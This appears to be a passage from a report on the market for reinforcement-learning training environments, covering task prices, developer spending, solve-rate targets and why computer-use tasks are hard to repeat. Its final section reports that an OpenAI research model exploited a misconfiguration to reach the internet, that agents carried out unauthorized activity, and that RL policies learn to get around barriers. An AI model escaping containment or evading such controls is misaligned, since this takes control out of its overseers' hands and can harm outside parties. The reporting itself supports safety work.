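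| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the normal price |

Contracts often run from hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million per quarter. Training on a task tends to cost more than buying it. Mechanize, a startup that builds environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task. Mechanize sells expensive tasks, so it has an interest in that comparison, but the reasoning is sound because a cheap task with a broken grader can waste more money in training than it saved at purchase.

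The larger totals are less certain. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with the $19 billion projected for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. In July 2026, the Chinese outlet Zhidongxi, citing The Information, reported that Mercor, a large supplier of training data, had first-half revenue of $614 million, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to the experts who do the work. ChinaTalk estimates that American firms sell Chinese developers roughly half a billion dollars of data, some of it environments. The Mercor and ChinaTalk figures cover all kinds of training data, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that no separate estimate exists for environments.

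These purchases also lose value as models improve. Buyers told Barber and Denain that they want tasks that the current model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested mixing tasks with solve rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, expecting the 0% tasks to become learnable later, and discarding a task once the model solves it in about 70% of attempts. Buyers who do this are adapting difficulty by hand, and they buy new tasks where RLVE would raise a difficulty setting. ChinaTalk reports that sellers hurry to sell each environment to as many customers as they can before stronger models make it worthless.

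Developers have disclosed little about whether they have automated this process. In its account of Muse Spark, Meta says that more than 1,000 physicians helped prepare the health data and that the gains from reinforcement learning carried over to tasks outside the training set. It does not say which environments it used, how many there were, whether their difficulty adapted or how much compute the training took. OpenAI's o1 charts originally left out even the relative amounts of compute. Makers of open models have given more detail. NVIDIA describes training on many environments at once, and *K2-Horizon* describes building science tasks, but neither account establishes that adaptive difficulty works at the largest scale.

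### Tasks that an agent can repeat

Some kinds of environment can't be bought. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that many copies of the model can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point. A programming task qualifies because a developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project.

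Patel's example of a task that fails this test is computer use, in which an agent operates websites and applications. The result is often easy to check, for example by seeing whether the agent ordered the right item. But a thousand agents can't all practise the same purchase on Amazon's website, because Amazon would detect and block them. Barber and Denain report that Amazon blocks most AI agents and has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool. Patel thinks this obstacle helps explain why computer use has improved more slowly than programming, though he also mentions a shortage of good visual training data and the amount of space video takes up in a model's input.

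GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so the problem has to be identical each time. If one shopping agent found an item in stock and another found it sold out, the difference in their rewards wouldn't show which agent shopped better. An adaptive environment also has to estimate the solve rate, which it can't do if the problem changes between attempts.

Copies of websites solve this. Patel expects models to build them well eventually, which would also be good practice at programming, but quality is a problem for now. One researcher told Barber and Denain that most people have a model write a buggy website that isn't useful for training. Automated repairs can fix many such faults, but Zhang and colleagues tested theirs on sites much simpler than a working copy of Slack.

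Building a company, winning a court case and running an election campaign are among the situations Patel cares about most, but nobody can copy them because they take months or years, depend on other people's reactions and happen once. His opponents reply that agents trained on enough repeatable tasks will learn to handle the others, and he accepts that this is an open question. As a reason for doubt, he cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models may get worse when they work with longer inputs than they trained on. This is a small piece of evidence, but it is directly relevant to adaptive environments because raising the difficulty of short tasks may not prepare a policy for long ones.

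### Training without the internet

Security is now a second reason for developers to train on copies. Singh reported for Reuters in October 2026 that one of OpenAI's internal research models exploited a misconfiguration on September 2 and briefly gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, then resumed reinforcement learning on October 1 with tighter controls and no internet access for frontier training.

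Under that rule, an environment can't send an agent to the live web to research a question, book a journey or use an online service. The developer has to store the pages in advance or build a substitute. Many tasks lose little from this, because stored pages make attempts easier to repeat and keep the answer from changing between them. The loss is greatest for tasks that depend on current information or on how real people and services respond, which are also the hardest to imitate.

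The restriction also protects people outside the company. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Reinforcement learning adds to the risk because a policy that gets more reward by getting around a barrier will learn to do it again, and harder environments train it to find ways around barriers. Containment therefore has to improve along with the policy. On October 22, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.
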